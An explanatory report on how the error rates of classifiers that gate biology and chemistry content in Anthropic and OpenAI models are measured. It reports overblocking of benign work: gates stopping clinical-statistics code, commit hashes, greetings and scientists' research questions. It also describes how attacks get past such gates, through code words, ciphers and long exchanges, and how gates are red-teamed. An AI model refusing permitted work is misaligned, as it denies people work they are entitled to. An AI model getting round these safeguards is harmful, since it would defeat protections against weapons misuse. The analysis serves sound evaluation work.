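# How Reliable Are the Error Rates of Classifiers That Gate Biology and Chemistry Content?

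## What a content gate does and how its errors are counted

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, put automatic filters around them. These filters are classifiers, which are programs (often smaller language models) that score how likely a text is to break a written rule. Biology and chemistry get some of the strictest filters because much of the knowledge used to make a vaccine or a pesticide would also help someone make a weapon. Knowledge that is useful both for legitimate research and for causing harm is called dual-use. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, run such filters and publish figures on how well they work.

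A gate is a classifier, or a chain of them, whose output decides whether the user gets the answer, a block, or a reply from a weaker model. Gates can make two kinds of mistake, stopping harmless requests and letting harmful ones through. The error rate for each kind depends heavily on which total the number of mistakes is divided by.

### One question on its way through

Suppose a student asks a chatbot how quickly an organophosphate insecticide breaks down in alkaline water. This is an ordinary environmental chemistry question, but a classifier may well give it a raised score because organophosphates also include nerve agents.

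*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first published design, in which one classifier scored the request and another scored the answer. The answer classifier produced a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word), and the system cut the answer off as soon as a score passed a set value. Each classifier processed only half of the conversation, which was a weakness because an answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless without the request that made the phrase a code for chemical reagents. The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), therefore uses an exchange classifier, which scores one user request together with the model's answer to it. It scores the request alone first, then keeps scoring, a batch of tokens at a time, while the model writes.

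Running a good classifier on everything takes a lot of computation, so the production version has two stages. The first is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the chatbot's activations, the long lists of internal numbers it computes as it works on the student's question. The chatbot computes these anyway, so the probe adds very little work. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The system also averages the probe's score over recent tokens so that one odd word cannot trigger it.

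If the averaged score passes a first cut-off, the system escalates the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It then mixes the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is a logit, a raw score where zero means even odds of harm and higher values mean harm is more likely. Suppose the probe gives the student's question +2 (a probability of 0.88) and the better classifier gives it −3. The mix is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, a probability of about 0.44. This is below the final cut-off of 0.5, so the student gets an answer and isn't told about the check.

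Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month on production traffic, meaning real users' exchanges with a deployed model. The probe escalated about 5.5% of all exchanges, and the full gate refused 0.05% of all exchanges, or roughly one in 110 of those escalated.

When the first-stage probe wrongly escalates a benign exchange, it only uses some extra computing time, but when it fails to escalate a harmful one, the mistake is final because the second classifier never receives the exchange. Developers therefore set the first cut-off low, and the first stage's false alarm rate alone reveals very little about what users experience.

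OpenAI's biology gate also has two steps, but the first is different. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a 2025 safety document for a model that can browse and use tools, a fast classifier first checks only whether the content is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model assigns the content to one of several threat categories, from weaponization down to general scientific explanation. The gate scans user messages, calls to outside tools and the final output.

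Gates also differ in what happens after a flag, which is the gate's decision that an exchange is harmful. The first Constitutional Classifiers stopped the answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a fallback instead: a flagged request to the company's Fable 5 model goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, and the user gets Opus 5's reply. This fallback is still a flag, but a count of refusals could easily leave it out.

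Models also refuse requests themselves, and these refusals can easily be mistaken for the gate's. Sharma and colleagues ran 1,000 chemistry-related user conversations through Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its gate. The model declined 3.6% of them (a model refusal), and the gate stopped a further 3.4% that the model had been willing to answer (a provider block). A user would see a 7% failure rate, but the gate caused only about half of those failures.

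### Where the threshold goes

A gate flags any exchange that scores above a cut-off, called its threshold. The student's exchange scored 0.44. If someone else's carefully disguised harmful request scored 0.41, no threshold could stop that request and let the student's exchange through. A threshold of 0.5 would let both through, 0.4 would stop both, and 0.43 would stop only the student's.

The trade-off exists because real scores overlap in this way. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so the gate catches more harmful exchanges but also stops more harmless ones. Raising it does the reverse. Scoring the answer as the model writes it makes the gate slightly stricter, because the answer ends if the score crosses the threshold at any point. A long, detailed, harmless reply probably has more chances to cross it than a short one.

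Developers choose the setting by limiting either false alarms or missed attacks, then reducing the other as far as they can. Sharma and colleagues limited false alarms. They tried combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that stopped the most attacks within three limits. The gate could raise the false-alarm rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a benchmark for needless refusals. On single-turn WildChat queries, the total false-alarm rate could not exceed 5%.

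OpenAI required its topic classifier to catch at least 95% of biology-related content and accepted the resulting false alarms. On the test data, the classifier caught 96.0% of that content, and about a quarter of what it marked as biology was something else. OpenAI acknowledges that its protections will sometimes block safe uses.

Some reported refusal rates may be settings rather than results. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, so they chose that rate before testing anything. They measured the 0.05% rate on a month of fresh traffic.

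The prototype that Sharma and colleagues opened to public attack favoured robustness so heavily that it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. An improved gate for the same policy refused about 1.74%, and fewer attacks succeeded against it in automated tests. Reducing one error increases the other only as long as the classifier stays the same. Better training data or a bigger classifier can reduce both by separating the scores of harmful and harmless content more clearly. Anthropic's 2026 update to Fable 5 also changed the classifier itself. The company rewrote the rules behind it, spelled out benign uses in detail and retrained it.

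### Four outcomes and their rates

To score a gate, someone has to say what the right decision would have been. That judgement is the reference label. An exchange is harmful if the label puts it inside what the gate's written policy says it should stop, and benign otherwise. Crossing the label with the gate's decision gives four outcomes:

- a true positive (TP) is a harmful exchange that the gate flags
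- a false negative (FN) is a harmful exchange that it lets through
- a false positive (FP) is a benign exchange that it flags
- a true negative (TN) is a benign exchange that it lets through

"Harmful" in this sense can differ greatly from its everyday meaning. Sharma and colleagues instruct their input classifier to flag any conversation that tries to teach the model a cipher, whatever the cipher conceals, so blocking a hobbyist's cipher puzzle counts as a true positive. Anthropic defines a false positive for Fable 5 as a flag on out-of-scope content, and it puts dual-use virology in scope. If a vaccine researcher's virology question is flagged and the weaker model replies, that flag therefore doesn't count as a false positive.

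A made-up example shows how the four outcomes turn into rates. Out of one million exchanges, 10,000 concern biology or chemistry, and 10 of those are harmful. The gate flags 508 exchanges, of which 8 are harmful and 500 are benign. For simplicity, all 508 concern biology or chemistry.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Benign, biology or chemistry | 500 | 9,490 | 9,990 |
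| Benign, everything else | 0 | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| All exchanges | 508 | 999,492 | 1,000,000 |

All the usual measures are ratios of cells in this table.

| Measure | Formula | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (prevalence) | (TP + FN) / all | 10 / 1,000,000 | 0.001% |
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / all | 508 / 1,000,000 | 0.05% |
| False-positive rate, all benign exchanges | FP / (FP + TN) | 500 / 999,990 | 0.05% |
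| False-positive rate, benign technical exchanges | FP / (FP + TN), technical only | 500 / 9,990 | 5% |
| Specificity, all benign exchanges | TN / (FP + TN) | 999,490 / 999,990 | 99.95% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 8 / 10 | 80% |
| False-negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 2 / 10 | 20% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 8 / 508 | 1.6% |

Specificity and the false-positive rate add up to 100%, as do sensitivity and the false-negative rate, so either number in a pair gives the other. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and here it is very low because harmful exchanges are so rare.

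Both false-positive rates are based on the same 500 mistakes by the same gate, divided by different totals. Across all 1,000,000 benign conversations, the rate is one in 2,000, because 990,000 of them are about recipes, code and homework essays. Among the remaining 10,000 technical conversations, the rate is one in 20, which is the rate a chemist asking chemistry questions faces. Leaving out the non-technical traffic does not change sensitivity or precision, because neither formula includes benign conversations that the gate correctly allowed.

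The hundredfold gap comes from the round numbers, but Sharma and colleagues found gaps in the same direction. Their chemical-weapons gate raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on general production traffic, compared with the 3.4 points on chemistry conversations. On the chemistry items of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its false-positive rate was 26.05%. Exam questions differ from user traffic, but a working chemist's questions are probably closer to GPQA than the average Claude.ai conversation is.

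The flag rate is the easiest of these figures to collect because it needs no reference labels, only the number of flags and the total number of questions. Without labels, however, it cannot show whether the gate missed harmful questions. If the gate in the example had flagged 508 benign questions and let all ten harmful ones through, its flag rate would still be 0.05%.

Published figures do not always make clear which ratio they report. Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the proportion of queries refused, which makes it a flag rate. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's plain-language account of the same system, describes the same 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false-positive rate. With harm this rare the two rates are almost equal, as in the example, so the slip barely changes the number. But a reader who sees a false-positive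 rate will think somebody checked which queries were harmless.

OpenAI's document gives recall and precision for its biology gate but no false-positive rate. Calculating one from those two numbers also requires the ratio of harmful to benign items in the test. The test items for the reasoning model were deliberately hard, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates from similarly difficult tests of a model without its gate do not represent average production traffic. Anthropic's headline figure for the Fable 5 update is a relative one, about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks, which could mean a drop from 40% to 6% or from 5% to 0.75%.

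The error rate of the gate in the example could truthfully be published as 0.05%, 5%, 20% or 1.6%, so readers need to know which of these rates a published "error rate" refers to.

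## Measuring how often harmless requests are blocked

To measure how often a gate blocks harmless requests, a developer first needs a large set of requests that are all or nearly all harmless. Anthropic has used three sources: production traffic, public chat logs such as WildChat, and benign questions from the field the gate covers. Each source gives the rate a different denominator, and the results for a single gate have ranged from 0.38% to 26%.

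### Three supplies of harmless requests

Production traffic contains each kind of request in proportion to real use, so it is the right basis for estimating how many complaints a gate will cause across a whole product. But it is private, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement, and it has no reference labels.

Public logs such as WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, avoid the privacy problem. Anyone can run a classifier on them, and two developers could compare their classifiers on the same conversations. But users of another product may ask for different things than ChatGPT users do.

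Testing a classifier on harmless biology and chemistry questions shows how often it blocks the kinds of requests that biologists and chemists make. But the questions aren't weighted by how often people ask them, so an exam question that nobody would type into a chatbot counts as much as one that thousands of students ask.

Sharma and colleagues tried one chemical-weapons gate on several of these sets:

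| Test set | What the gate did |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |
| 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat | blocked a further 3.4% that the model had not refused |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark | flagged 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA | flagged 26.05% |

MMLU and GPQA both consist of ordinary exam chemistry, and the rates still differ by a factor of 17. Sharma and colleagues put this down to the classifier's limited grasp of hard technical material, and they found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer questions from both sets. They made that comparison with robustness fixed at only 20%, however, while the finished system blocked about 95% of attacks. The trend may look different at a setting that anyone would deploy. (The choice of questions matters even more with benchmarks written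 to sit close to the boundary, which a later section covers.)

The chemistry conversations come closest to what a working chemist might send. Sharma and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge whether each WildChat conversation asked for chemistry information. They kept those it marked with at least 99% confidence, then drew 500 single-turn and 500 multi-turn examples. They describe these examples as benign, but the filter didn't check for harmlessness, so a few of the 34 extra blocks may have been correct. For 34 blocks in 1,000 conversations, the 95% interval from sampling error alone is about 2.3% to 4.5%.

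The 3.4% also leaves out any conversation that both the model and the gate would have stopped. The model refused 3.6% by itself, so the gate's full flag rate on this set could be between 3.4% and 7.0%.

### From 0.38% to 0.05%

The 5,000 conversations behind the January 2025 figure came from both free and paying users of Claude.ai. A rise of 0.38 percentage points amounts to 19 conversations. Anthropic said in its announcement of the paper that the rise was not statistically significant, but the sample was small for detecting a change of this size.

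Suppose the model refused 100 of the 5,000 conversations without the gate and 119 with it. If these were two unrelated samples, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.2 to +0.95 percentage points. The test could not rule out either zero effect or an effect two and a half times as large as the reported figure.

The samples probably shouldn't be treated as unrelated. A gate placed on top of a chatbot can only add refusals, so if Sharma and colleagues scored the same replies with and without it, all 19 changes went in the same direction, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. A paired comparison would treat the increase as real and put it at roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. The published error bars assume unpaired samples, so the "not significant" result seems to reflect the choice of test more than the gate's effect.

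Cunningham and colleagues obtained the 0.05% figure differently, from a shadow deployment, in which a gate scores real traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. The gate ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. A month of traffic should leave little sampling error, but a shadow deployment doesn't capture how users react to being blocked. Once the gate is live, a user whose request it blocks may rephrase and try again, and each further block adds to the count.

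Anthropic's plain-language account describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The arithmetic is right, but the two numbers measure different things. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals, so it excludes requests the model would have refused anyway. The 0.05% is a flag rate, which includes those requests. This biases the comparison against the newer gate.

The rules also differ in scope. The 0.38% gate covered only chemical weapons, while Cunningham and colleagues built and tested their systems around chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The 2025 gate with the broader rules refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic.

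Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older two-classifier design and measured it themselves. They report these production figures for the four systems they compared:

| System | WildChat setting | Production refusal rate | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.1% | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | 0.1% | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.1% for the second stage alone | 0.036% | 27.8 |
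| Probe plus classifier (the final system) | none given | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system refuses about 32% fewer requests than the rebuilt older design, but about 39% more than the two-stage cascade that came just before it. Its main advantage over the cascade is that it costs one-eighth as much to run, and it also did better in attack testing. That may well be a good trade, but a reader who sees only the 87% figure would assume that each new version refused fewer requests than the last.

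Even this table is not a perfectly controlled comparison. According to the matching chart's caption, the rates come from each system's first week on production traffic, and requests can differ from week to week.

### What a WildChat threshold does on other traffic

Cunningham and colleagues set both the rebuilt older design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the older design's rate was 0.073%, and the exchange classifier's was about half that. Why did the older design's rate differ from 0.1%, and why was the exchange classifier's so much lower?

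To calibrate the classifier, the developer runs it over WildChat and sets the threshold at the score that one in a thousand conversations exceeds. That score then stays fixed, but the share of other traffic above it depends on what that traffic contains.

Cunningham and colleagues don't explain the gap, but a difference in subject mix could produce one of this size without any change in the gate. If 2% of WildChat conversations concerned biology or chemistry, and the gate flagged 5% of those and nothing else, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat. If only 1% of production traffic concerned those subjects, the same gate with the same threshold would flag 0.05% of it. The 2%, 5% and 1% figures are invented for illustration.

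Two classifiers with the same flag rate on WildChat can also flag different kinds of exchanges. If one flags mostly chemistry homework and the other mostly strange formatting, their rates will diverge on traffic that contains more of either. The cascade's rate is also low partly because Cunningham and colleagues set its second stage to flag 0.1% of exchanges when run alone, and the first stage can only reduce the number of exchanges that reach it.

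If a threshold is set to flag 0.1% of a calibration sample of 10,000 conversations, its position depends on only the ten highest-scoring ones. Ten flagged conversations are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. A sample of a million would make that range much narrower, so the size of the calibration set is worth publishing.

Much of the fall since 2025 may have happened because the developers chose a lower limit. The 2025 gate had a limit of 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and added 0.38 points on production traffic. The rebuilt version had a limit of 0.1% and produced a rate of 0.073%. Both production rates were about three quarters of the WildChat limit, as one would expect if the production rate mostly followed the limit. This could be a coincidence, because the older gate also had to satisfy other limits.

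Classifiers with equal flag rates on WildChat can also differ in how often they flag scientists' harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues tested their linear probe and their separate classifiers at the same 0.1% setting, and they report that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests but give no figure. The missing figure matters because the probe supplies 55% of the final score for every escalated exchange. The second classifier may correct most of the probe's mistakes, but we can't tell from the published numbers.

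### When a flag rate is a false-positive rate

Cunningham and colleagues variously call their WildChat setting a refusal rate, a flag rate and a false-positive rate. The terms are interchangeable only when nearly every flag is wrong. As long as harmful exchanges are a tiny share of traffic,

false-positive rate ≈ flag rate × (1 − precision)

In the earlier made-up example, precision is very low, so the flag rate and the false-positive rate are almost equal. But if the flag rate is 0.05%, the false-positive rate is 0.025% at 50% precision and 0.005% at 90% precision. To measure precision, people or a trusted second system must read a sample of the flagged exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues do not report doing this.

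Although few people are trying to build weapons, many flags could still be correct, because the gate's written policy also covers people who test jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around the safeguards) for fun or for a prize. These people can each send hundreds of prompts. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack one of its gates for a week, and the 339 participants who passed at least one question made more than 300,000 chat attempts, or nearly 900 each. A flag rate of 0.05% is 500 flags per million exchanges. One person as active as those participants per million ordinary exchanges could account for all 500 flags, if the gate caught most of the attempts.

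If a gate does better than chance, its overall flag rate is an upper limit on the share of benign exchanges it flags. A gate that flags 0.05% of all exchanges, for example, flags at most 0.05% of benign ones. This limit is useful for judging the burden on the average user, but it may not hold for a particular group, such as biologists.

### Fable 5 and the 85% cut

The launch of Claude Fable 5 shows how much the rate for one group can differ from the average. When Anthropic announced the model in June 2026, it said that Fable would hand most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Both statements can be true because most sessions have nothing to do with biology. The 5% also covers cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities, so the share due to biology must be smaller.

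The rates that outside testers found varied widely with the subject of the questions. *The Batch*, the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected several of these rates in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026). Artificial Analysis, which compares models on a composite of ten tests, saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another evaluation company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

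Vals AI also published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, which covers biology, physics and chemistry. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions the gate blocked, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted each block as a wrong answer. The 37.6-point difference is the share of questions that the gate blocked and Opus 4.8 then got right. The gate must therefore have blocked at least 37.6% of the test, and probably about 40%, since Opus 4.8 presumably got some of the blocked questions wrong.

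The update of August 2026, which Anthropic credits with cutting biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, leaves more open than the starting level. A relative cut also doesn't show who benefits. Imagine 100 biology requests that all fell back before the update:

| Kind of request | Fallbacks before | Fallbacks after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday health and school questions | 90 | 5 |
| Professional research questions | 10 | 10 |
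| All | 100 | 15 |

The total falls by 85%, but a student sees a drop of 94% and a virologist sees no change. The real split is unknown, but this pattern fits Anthropic's statement that everyday health and educational questions benefit most, while requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back and the model is not yet usable for professional biology research.

The table also shows that fallbacks and false positives can fall by different amounts. Dual-use research is in scope for this gate, so it is correct to flag the ten research questions. False positives in the example fell from 90 to 5, a drop of about 94%, while fallbacks fell by 85%. But a classifier can also reduce fallbacks by missing more harmful requests. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it doesn't give a rate.

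A later help article, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Anthropic gives this as part of its reason for billing customers when the biology gate stops a request before the model has written anything. The article gives no numbers for the ranking, and biologists could still be blocked often, since Anthropic warns in the same article that a large fraction of dual-use biology queries may still fall back to another model. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some content that is very likely benign, as a safety margin.

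### Flags on requests that have nothing to do with biology

A test set of chemistry questions will miss some of the gate's mistakes. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help article for programmers, lists content that can set off the company's weapons gate by accident. The list includes Base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits), hexadecimal sequences, git commit hashes (the long codes that identify saved versions of a program), and long system prompts with intricate conditional logic.

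These flags are a side effect of the defence against ciphers. Sharma and colleagues told their classifier to flag dialogues that teach the model a cipher, and also any dialogue too garbled for it to identify the topic. A classifier trained this way may mistake a commit hash for a hidden message. But a programmer who pastes one in isn't teaching the model a cipher, so the flag is a false positive.

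Some mistakes involve more than one field, and benchmarks may miss them. Addy Osmani, a software engineer, reports in a 2026 field note that Fable 5 downgraded his request for a statistics calculator for clinical trial data. The task is ordinary programming with a medical subject, so a benchmark of biology questions would probably leave it out, and a benchmark of coding tasks might too.

Content the user didn't type can trigger a flag. Anthropic says that Fable 5's checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files, search results and material from connected services. In The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026), Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 flagged inputs such as "Hello", and that essentially every session on his account switched to the weaker model at the first turn. If his files or saved context discuss disease,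 that material may have triggered the flags. A test that sends isolated questions in fresh sessions can't reproduce this.

Users also affect the rates by adapting to the classifier. Anthropic advises programmers to leave out encoded strings where they can and to rephrase requests to avoid biology when their application doesn't need it. Customers who follow that advice are blocked less often, so the production flag rate falls even though the classifier hasn't changed. The rates also leave out requests that people have given up sending.

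### From one request to a whole task

Most published rates are per request, but people increasingly use these models for jobs that take many requests, such as analysing a data set or writing a program. If each request has a probability p of a wrongful block, and the blocks are independent, then the chance of at least one block in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each harmless request has a 5% chance of being blocked, a task of 20 requests has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of finishing without a block, so 64% of such tasks are blocked at least once.

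| Block rate per request | 20 requests | 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 5% | 64% | 99.4% |

Blocks are not independent, because requests within a task share a subject and often the same files. Suppose there are 100 tasks of 20 requests each, and 100 of the 2,000 requests are blocked, a rate of 5%. If the blocks fall at random, about 64 tasks have at least one. If they are concentrated in as few tasks as possible, five tasks have every request blocked and the other 95 have none. Famulare's account looks like the second pattern, and a programmer who occasionally pastes in a hash is probably closer to the first.

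Anthropic's two headline figures are also harder to compare because Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues counted queries. If conversations averaged five queries, and a single flag counted as a refusal of the whole conversation, then 0.05% of queries would be about 0.25% of conversations, which is much closer to Sharma and colleagues' 0.38%. Neither the average length nor the exact counting rule is public, so the correction could be smaller, but it can't lower the newer figure.

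Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, according to its evaluators. If a typical task took 20 requests and the blocks were independent, blocking only about 2% of requests would produce that rate. The 35% figure calls for some caution, though, because *The Batch* also gives pass rates of 22.8% on untouched tasks, 17.6% on diverted tasks and 22.0% overall, which are consistent only if about 15% of tasks were diverted. The evaluators may have counted refusals and diversions differently.

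The consequences of a block matter as much as its frequency. In Anthropic's own apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model after a switch unless the user changes it back. If the user does, the classifier may trigger again because the blocked request is still part of the conversation. On the API, automatic switching is off unless the customer sets it up, so an unattended job can stop at step 12 of 20. A per-request count would record that as one block in 12 requests.

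## Measuring how often harmful requests get through

Production traffic contains millions of harmless requests but very few harmful ones. At the made-up base rate used earlier, ten harmful exchanges per million, a developer would have to read 100 million exchanges to find 1,000 harmful ones. The harmful exchanges the classifier missed would also be the easiest for a reader to overlook, because the features that led to the classifier's error may well mislead a reader too.

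Developers therefore write their own harmful test items, generate them with a language model, pay people to attack the system, or reuse attacks that worked on an earlier version. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combined risky and borderline cases from production traffic with conversations its investigations team chose, and added synthetic examples of behaviour it had not yet seen from real users.

A miss rate from such a set depends on which items the developer included, and adding more items of the same kind won't make it measure the share of real attacks that succeed. Some developers instead report how many serious failures paid testers find per thousand attempts. The two figures can differ by a factor of several hundred for the same gate.

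### Misses on a fixed set of attacks

Sharma and colleagues tested their 2025 gate with 10,000 generated attack prompts. Without the gate, 86% of the attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with it 4.4% did. The 4.4% is a share of all attacks, including the 14% that the model refused without the gate. If adding the gate didn't make any failed attack succeed, it missed 5.1% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked (4.4 of every 86), which is closer to a false-negative rate for the gate.

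Cunningham and colleagues instead used a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They included only testers whose exchanges had never been in the training data, so the classifiers could not have learned those testers' habits.

An attack can fail without any help from the gate, because the model refuses or gives a useless answer. Someone therefore has to judge each answer, and here a language model does it. A model without safeguards first answers the same question. From its answer, a language model draws up a rubric, which is a list of the key points that a detailed harmful answer would contain. Further calls to a language model then check how many of those points appear in the answer the tester obtained. In the tests with live attackers, an answer counts as harmful if it earns at least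 half the unguarded model's score, so if the unguarded answer meets 12 criteria, six are enough. For the fixed set, Cunningham and colleagues used the same kind of grading and added filters to exclude refusals. (Graders of this kind make mistakes of their own, which a later section covers.)

An attack succeeds if the answer is harmful and the classifier never flags the exchange. With thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the best linear probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. If that rate is out of all 7,000 exchanges, about 98 attacks succeeded, and the 95% interval for sampling error is about 1.2% to 1.7%.

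Cunningham and colleagues don't make clear whether the denominator includes attempts that drew no harmful answer. If only 3,500 of the 7,000 attempts drew one, 98 misses would be a false-negative rate of 2.8%.

The figure may also be too low because of when the classifier flags an answer. The rubric covers the whole answer, but an attack counts as stopped if the classifier flags it at any point while the model is writing, even if the user has already read everything but the last paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their method may underestimate attack success, presumably for this reason. They also cut the test exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the result doesn't cover attacks that need more text.

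The 1.4% probably overstates how often the deployed gate misses these attacks, because it comes from a single component, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4. The deployed gate adds a second classifier, and the probe and the small Haiku-based classifier together did substantially better than either did alone.

The sampling interval is probably too narrow as well, because testers send many variations of a promising idea, so the 7,000 exchanges are not 7,000 independent attacks. If all 98 misses came from one idea, anyone who learned it could get past the gate almost every time, and the 1.4% would mostly reflect how often that idea appears in the set. That gate would be far more dangerous to rely on than one with the same miss rate whose misses were 98 unrelated flukes, because an attacker would struggle to repeat any of those.

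### Choosing the weights on the test set

Cunningham and colleagues tried several pairs of classifiers on this set, mixing the two scores as the production gate does. For each pair, they chose the weighting that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set and reported results on that same set. This biases the result in the gate's favour, because part of the chosen weighting's advantage is luck with these particular exchanges and won't carry over to new ones.

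The bias is probably small here. Suppose a developer tries eleven weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the true rate is 1.0% for every one of them. With 7,000 exchanges, each measured rate would have a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points. If the eleven measurements were independent, the lowest would be about 0.8% on average. But they all use the same exchanges, so they tend to rise and fall together, which brings the lowest closer to 1.0%. Cunningham and colleagues also found that equal weights were close to the best choice for the probe and the small classifier, and the production system's weights of 0.55 and 0.45 are close to equal.

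Still, the tuning gives the ensembles an unfair advantage over single classifiers, which have no weight to adjust. The probe's own 1.4% doesn't depend on these weights, but it is the lowest rate among versions that used different numbers of the model's layers, all compared on the same kind of data, so it may have a milder form of the same bias. A developer can avoid this bias by making every choice using data from half of the testers and reporting the result for the other half.

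### Recall in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI reports recall, which is 100% minus the false-negative rate. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives a separate figure for each tier of the biology gate:

| Tier | What it has to find | Test material | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | biology-related content | prompts and answers that represent production traffic, with synthetic labels | 96.0% |
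| Reasoning monitor | weaponization or high-risk dual-use content among biology conversations | deliberately hard examples, labelled by biology experts | 83.8% |

The topic classifier's 96.0% recall is for biology in general, most of which is harmless. Its recall for harmful biology could be higher if dangerous requests tend to use unmistakable vocabulary, or lower if attackers hide the subject.

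The monitor's 83.8% recall was measured on a set that includes jailbreaks an earlier version had missed, so it doesn't mean that the monitor misses 16% of ordinary harmful requests. It also doesn't show how the monitor would handle an attack nobody has tried yet. The other hard examples include borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual-use content, where a miss may be much less serious than a missed weaponization request.

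OpenAI doesn't give the size of either test set. If the monitor's set had 50 harmful items and the monitor caught 42 of them, the 95% interval would run from about 71% to 92%. If it caught 419 of 500, the interval would be about 80% to 87%. A five-point change between two system cards could be noise with 50 harmful items, and would be more likely to reflect a real difference with 500.

The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra reports the performance of both tiers together. This is more useful than a separate recall for each tier because it counts harmful content that never reaches the second tier. OpenAI says the reasoning monitor performs about as well as GPT-5.5's did, but the test set is again deliberately hard.

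The same card includes an outside test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, which ran its own set of requests against Astra with the model's safeguards on. Astra answered 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 33.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%.

SecureBio counted the gate's blocks together with the model's own refusals, including "soft" refusals, where the model replies without really answering. SecureBio also assigned the labels, so some of the 17.1% may be content that OpenAI's policy allows. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio noted that the answers that got through varied considerably in risk.

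### Sensitivity of chained classifiers

When one classifier decides what a second one sees, their misses add up. Suppose the first stage passes on 95% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 90% of those it receives. Out of 1,000 harmful exchanges, the first stage loses 50. The second receives 950, flags 855 and misses 95. The chain's sensitivity is therefore

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

or 85.5%, and its false-negative rate is 14.5%.

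The calculation works only if the 90% refers to exchanges that the first stage passed on. If a developer tested each stage separately on all 1,000 exchanges, the first would miss 50 and the second 100, but some of these could be the same exchanges. If none are the same, the chain misses 150 and has a sensitivity of 85%. If the second stage misses all 50 that the first stage missed, the chain misses 100 and has a sensitivity of 90%.

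Multiplying the 2025 card's 96.0% by its 83.8% doesn't give the share of harmful biology that OpenAI's gate catches, because the two figures come from different test sets and the 96.0% isn't a recall for harmful content. The card doesn't report what share of disguised harmful requests the topic classifier recognises. If it recognised 70%, to take an invented figure, and the monitor caught 83.8% of those, the gate would catch 59%, compared with the 80.4% that the multiplication gives.

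Cunningham and colleagues leave a similar gap. They set the first threshold in their two-stage cascade to flag "the vast majority" of attacks from internal test data, but they don't give the percentage. The sensitivity of the whole cascade can't exceed that percentage, however good the second classifier is.

Adding classifiers side by side has the opposite effect. In Astra's gate, OpenAI runs more than one topic classifier and escalates anything that any of them flags. Two independent classifiers with 95% recall each would have a combined recall of 99.75%, because a request would get past them only if both missed it. If they always missed the same requests, their combined recall would stay at 95%.

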